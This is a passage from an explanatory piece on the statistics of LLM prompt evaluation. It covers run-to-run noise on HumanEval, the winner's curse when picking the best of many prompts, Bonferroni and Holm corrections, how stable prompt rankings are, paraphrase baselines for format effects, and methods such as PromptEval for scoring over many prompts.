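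The size of the noise is unknown because the study ran no repeats, but it is mostly prediction noise, since all the prompts used the same problems. For an error of 1.5 points, two runs of an unchanged prompt would have to disagree on about 12 of the 164 problems, which is probably too many for greedy decoding. GPT-5.4's five attempts imply about seven disagreements between two runs, and reordering the requests in *Exact on Paper* flipped at most about two. Some of the 6-point ranges therefore probably came from the prompts, but a few repeats of the baseline would have been much better evidence. GPT-4o-mini's range of 14.6 points is stronger evidence of a prompt effect, since chance could produce it only if two runs disagreed on about 70 problems.

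Ranges from studies with different numbers of formats are not comparable. In the Humboldt experiment, GPT-4o's scores ranged over 2.8 points across four layouts, less than half of GPT-4.1's range across 27 prompts. Dividing each range by its d₂ gives similar estimated standard deviations, 1.4 points for the four layouts and 1.5 for the 27 prompts. Researchers should report the standard deviation across formats along with the range, because it doesn't keep growing as they try more formats.

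### Why the winning score is too high

The top-scoring prompt usually wins partly because it is good and partly because it was lucky. The luck does not carry over to new questions, so it scores lower on them on average. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. With 27 equally good prompts and a standard error of 1.5 points, the winner's score is 3 points too high on average.

If the prompts differ in quality, some of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model this for systems that rewrite their own prompts. Let s be the standard deviation of the prompts' true accuracies and e the standard deviation of the errors. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²), and only a share s²/(s² + e²) of the winner's lead over the average is real. The rest is the overstatement:

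overstatement = κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

where κ is the best score's expected lead in standard deviations, or 2.0 for 27 prompts. If s and e are both 1.5 points, the winner leads the average by 4.2 points, and half of that is luck.

*Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes two quantities that are both called the winner's curse. One is the gap between the winner's score and its true accuracy, which matters to someone about to use that prompt. The other is the gap between the winner's score and the true accuracy of the best option, which may not be the winner.

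Scoring the winner on fresh questions corrects the overstatement, because luck on those questions played no part in the choice. A paired comparison requires running the old prompt on the same fresh questions. Rerunning the original questions averages out the luck of single runs, but it doesn't correct for a winner that happens to suit those particular questions.

Hu and Tang measured the overstatement with small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions for 20 rounds. Each round produced four candidates, and the system kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of selection questions. They also scored the results on 600 held-out questions. With 16 selection questions, the final score on those questions was 13 to 20 points higher than held-out accuracy. With 256, it was 1 to 5 points higher.

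The same problem appeared in GEPA, a published program that searches for better prompts. With 16 selection questions from GSM8K, GEPA's own scores showed a 6.2-point gain for a prompt that did 0.9 points worse on held-out questions. The model already scored 95%, so it had little room to improve. A set of 16 questions is also much smaller than HumanEval, and the experiments included no coding tasks.

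Checking the gain on unused questions can take far fewer replies than the search. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 such questions took 128 replies, a tenth as many as the search with 16 questions. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. Measuring a gain of a few points would still take several hundred questions.

Splitting a small benchmark leaves few questions in each part. Using half of HumanEval for choosing and half for testing leaves 82 problems for each, and if 10% of answers flip, the final difference has a standard error of 3.5 points. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, instead average the results of ten random splits, each time choosing on one half of the questions and scoring on the other. This lets them use the same question for choosing in one split and scoring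 in another.

On mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, they found that reporting the top score without a split gave results that were, on average, 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value. The reference is a weighted average across prompts, not the best prompt's true accuracy, so part of the difference is that prompt's real lead over the others. For example, two prompts scoring 30% and 40% receive weights of about 47% and 53%.

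### 351 pairs from 27 prompts

Twenty-seven prompts make 27 × 26 / 2 = 351 pairs. If all the prompts were equally good and each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, about 18 pairs would look significant. These false positives tend to come in groups, since one prompt that scores high by chance can beat many others.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, which keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%. It raises the minimum gap that McNemar's exact test can detect:

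| Comparisons | Threshold for each | Fewest flips, all in one direction | Gap on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, chosen in advance | 0.05 | 6 | 3.7 points |
| 26, each prompt against the baseline | 0.0019 | 11 | 6.7 points |
| 351, every pair | 0.00014 | 14 | 8.5 points |

After correction for 351 comparisons, no difference between two GPT-4.1 prompts could be significant, because the best and worst scores were only ten problems apart. For GPT-4.1-mini, Jadhav and colleagues found no significant difference between the prompts in any pair they tested.

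The correction also changes how to read their results for the older models. GPT-4o's best and worst prompts differ by 21 problems with an odds ratio of 6.25, which implies that 25 problems were solved only with the best prompt and 4 only with the worst. The exact p-value is about 0.0001, so this difference remains significant after the correction. GPT-4o-mini's fall from 82.9% with extreme urgency alone to 73.2% with a combined prompt has a p-value of 0.004 and does not remain significant. Correcting for all 351 pairs is appropriate because both comparisons involve prompts picked for their high or low scores.

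Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives as Bonferroni and never finds fewer differences. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. With p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, only the smallest is significant under Bonferroni, while all three are significant under Holm. Researchers can also avoid most of the correction by naming one or two comparisons before they see any scores.

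Strict tests can hinder the search for a good prompt. In Hu and Tang's experiments, requiring a significant McNemar result before accepting each change reduced the final held-out gain by 7.4 and 12.3 points for two models on a question-classification task, because it rejected many real improvements. Someone searching for a prompt can pick the highest scorer and save the strict test for the fresh questions.

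### How often the top prompt changes

In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether different samples of questions lead to the same choice of prompt. They wrote 20 prompts each for GSM8K and MMLU, varying the instructions, the reasoning cues and the required output. Three small open models answered random subsets of 50, 100 and 200 questions, using greedy decoding. The researchers drew five subsets of each size and ran all 20 prompts on each subset.

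The table shows how many different prompts came top across the five subsets:

| Model | GSM8K, 50 questions | GSM8K, 200 questions | MMLU, 50 questions | MMLU, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

No prompt scored highest on all five subsets for any combination of model, benchmark and subset size. Even with 200 questions per subset, the prompt that most often scored highest did so on only one to three of the five.

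The full rankings were more stable. For Mistral-7B on GSM8K, the average rank correlation between subsets rose from 0.67 with 50 questions to 0.88 with 200, yet three different prompts still came top. Bad prompts are easy to identify, but the best ones are often too close to separate. This instability matters a lot for a claim that one prompt is the best, but less to someone who just needs a good prompt, since choosing the worse of two nearly equal prompts lowers the score only slightly.

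Du and colleagues suggest penalising prompts whose scores vary between subsets. Their rule subtracts the standard error from each prompt's average and picks the prompt with the highest result. They tested it by choosing a prompt on four subsets and scoring it on the fifth. The tests give little evidence for the rule. Across 18 combinations of model, benchmark and size, it did better than the plain average in six, worse in four and the same in eight. Its largest gain was 8.4 points, for Qwen on 50 GSM8K questions, but with 100 questions it lost 2 points.

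### Harmless paraphrases as a baseline

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compared to What?* that almost any edit to a prompt changes some answers. Changed answers after adding a persona or a new layout are therefore not enough to credit that particular feature. Its effect should exceed both the variation between repeated runs of the same prompt and the variation from harmless paraphrases.

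One experiment swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a single sentence instead changed 14.1% of the answers. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the 14.9% figure is not evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender.

Their main test used 100 patient descriptions, three yes-or-no questions about care and two Llama models. They swapped or removed words that revealed gender, added expressions of uncertainty, or made the language more colourful. The baseline paraphrases changed a similar share of the tokens where possible, because larger edits flip more answers. On one question, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of changed tokens rose from 5% to 60%.

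Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed a larger effect than repeated sampling of the unchanged prompt. Only two of those 14 also had a larger effect than the paraphrases, both for colourful language on the smaller model. Yang and colleagues used five measures of change, which made 120 tests against the paraphrases. Five of these were significant after a Bonferroni correction.

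The paraphrases explain only part of the drop from 14 effects to two. The comparison with repeated sampling used a different statistic and a less demanding test. Some paraphrases may also have changed the medical meaning, which would make real effects harder to detect. The method can still detect strong effects. When the models were asked whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87% of one model's answers and 96% of the other's.

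Counting flips alone can miss a small but consistent effect. In another test, Qwen3-32B classified short biographies as describing professors or nurses. Swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, but changing a biography to female consistently lowered the model's relative preference for "professor". Similarly, a new format might flip no more answers than a paraphrase but turn most of them from wrong to right. A format study should therefore compare both the number of flips and the net change in score with those from paraphrasing.

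The same control would help interpret the urgency results on HumanEval+, where the baseline prompt apparently contained no request. Testing a neutral sentence of similar length that asks the model to complete the function would show how much of GPT-4o-mini's gain came from the urgency.

### Scores over a sample of prompts

Testers can also treat their prompts as a sample of the many that people might reasonably write, and report the mean, the spread and the worst case. The worst score tends to fall as the number of prompts grows, just as the best score tends to rise. A low percentile, such as the 10th, is more stable.

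Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, made the case for this approach with 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million replies. For most tasks, they used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write paraphrases of the instructions, checked them by hand, and tested each one on 100 questions. They proposed reporting the maximum over the prompts, the average, and a combined score:

combined = maximum × (1 − (maximum − average))

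On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B scored 74% with its best prompt and 17% on average. Its combined score is 0.74 × 0.43, or 32%, where 0.43 is one minus the gap between those two scores. The models are old. The best score from about 200 prompts on 100 questions also depends a good deal on luck, and Mizrahi and colleagues advise checking the chosen prompt on new samples.

They also estimated the average by drawing a random paraphrase for each question. One such pass takes no more compute than a run with a single prompt, and its expected score is the average over all the prompts, but it does not show how much scores vary between prompts.

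PromptEval, introduced in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024), estimates the whole distribution of scores over 100 or more prompts from a fraction of the replies. In the version that Zhang and colleagues tested, it fits a Rasch model to the observed results and uses it to fill in the rest:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

where a measures how well the prompt works and b how hard the question is. The Rasch model assumes that a better prompt is better on every question. That is doubtful, since Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, tested four models and found that a single prompt template was rarely best or worst on all examples. The interaction between template and example accounted for 54% of the variability per example. Errors of this kind may partly cancel in an average, but they make predictions for individual questions unreliable.

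Newer methods spend the budget adaptively. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (2026) looks for the best configuration by deciding after each batch of replies which one to test further. Its experiments cover budgets of up to 10% of a full evaluation. For 100 prompts on HumanEval's 164 problems, the costs would be:

| Method | Replies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed prompt | 164 | Score with that prompt |
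| Random prompt for each question | 164 | Average over prompts |
| PromptEval, observing 5% | 820 | Estimated distribution over prompts |
| Adaptive search, up to 10% | 1,640 | Probable best prompt |
| Every prompt on every question | 16,400 | All scores, one run each |

None of these totals includes repeated runs. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, offer a method for dividing a fixed budget between more questions and more repeats to get the narrowest confidence interval. Saving replies does not remove the winner's curse. Zhang and colleagues note that when every reply is observed, PromptEval's estimate for the winning prompt equals the top score, so the winner still needs to be tested on fresh questions.

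### One prompt, the best prompt or an average

Testing with a single fixed prompt shows how models compare on that prompt. It takes little compute and is easy to reproduce, and if testers choose the prompt before seeing any results, there is no winner's curse. It suits a company whose product will use that prompt, or a developer comparing versions of one model. It is weaker evidence of which model is better in general, because the prompt may happen to suit one of them. In *Brittlebench*, a single change to the prompts often reordered the models. A benchmark's official prompt may also be atypical. For four early OpenAI models, Mizrahi and colleagues found that the original instructions beat the estimated average over paraphrases in 72.5% of cases.

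A model's score with its best prompt shows what it can do after prompt tuning, which is what a developer who plans to tune needs to know. A fixed prompt could make a capable model look poor because the prompt doesn't suit it. Comparing best scores is fair only if every model gets the same search effort and the winning prompts are scored on fresh questions. If a company tries 27 equally good prompts on its own model and one on a competitor's, a random error of 1.5 points in each score gives its model a 3-point advantage on average, even if the two models are equally capable.

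An average over prompts predicts how well a model will do for people who write their own prompts. It depends on which prompts are sampled, and awkward ones that nobody would use can lower it. Models can also rank differently by average score than by best score. On a set of simple language tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues found that models based on LLaMA were competitive with models based on Google's T5 when each used its best prompt, but tended to fall behind on average because they failed badly with many of the paraphrases. A developer with time to tune prompts could reasonably have chosen either family, but T5 would have been the safer choice for a public chatbot.
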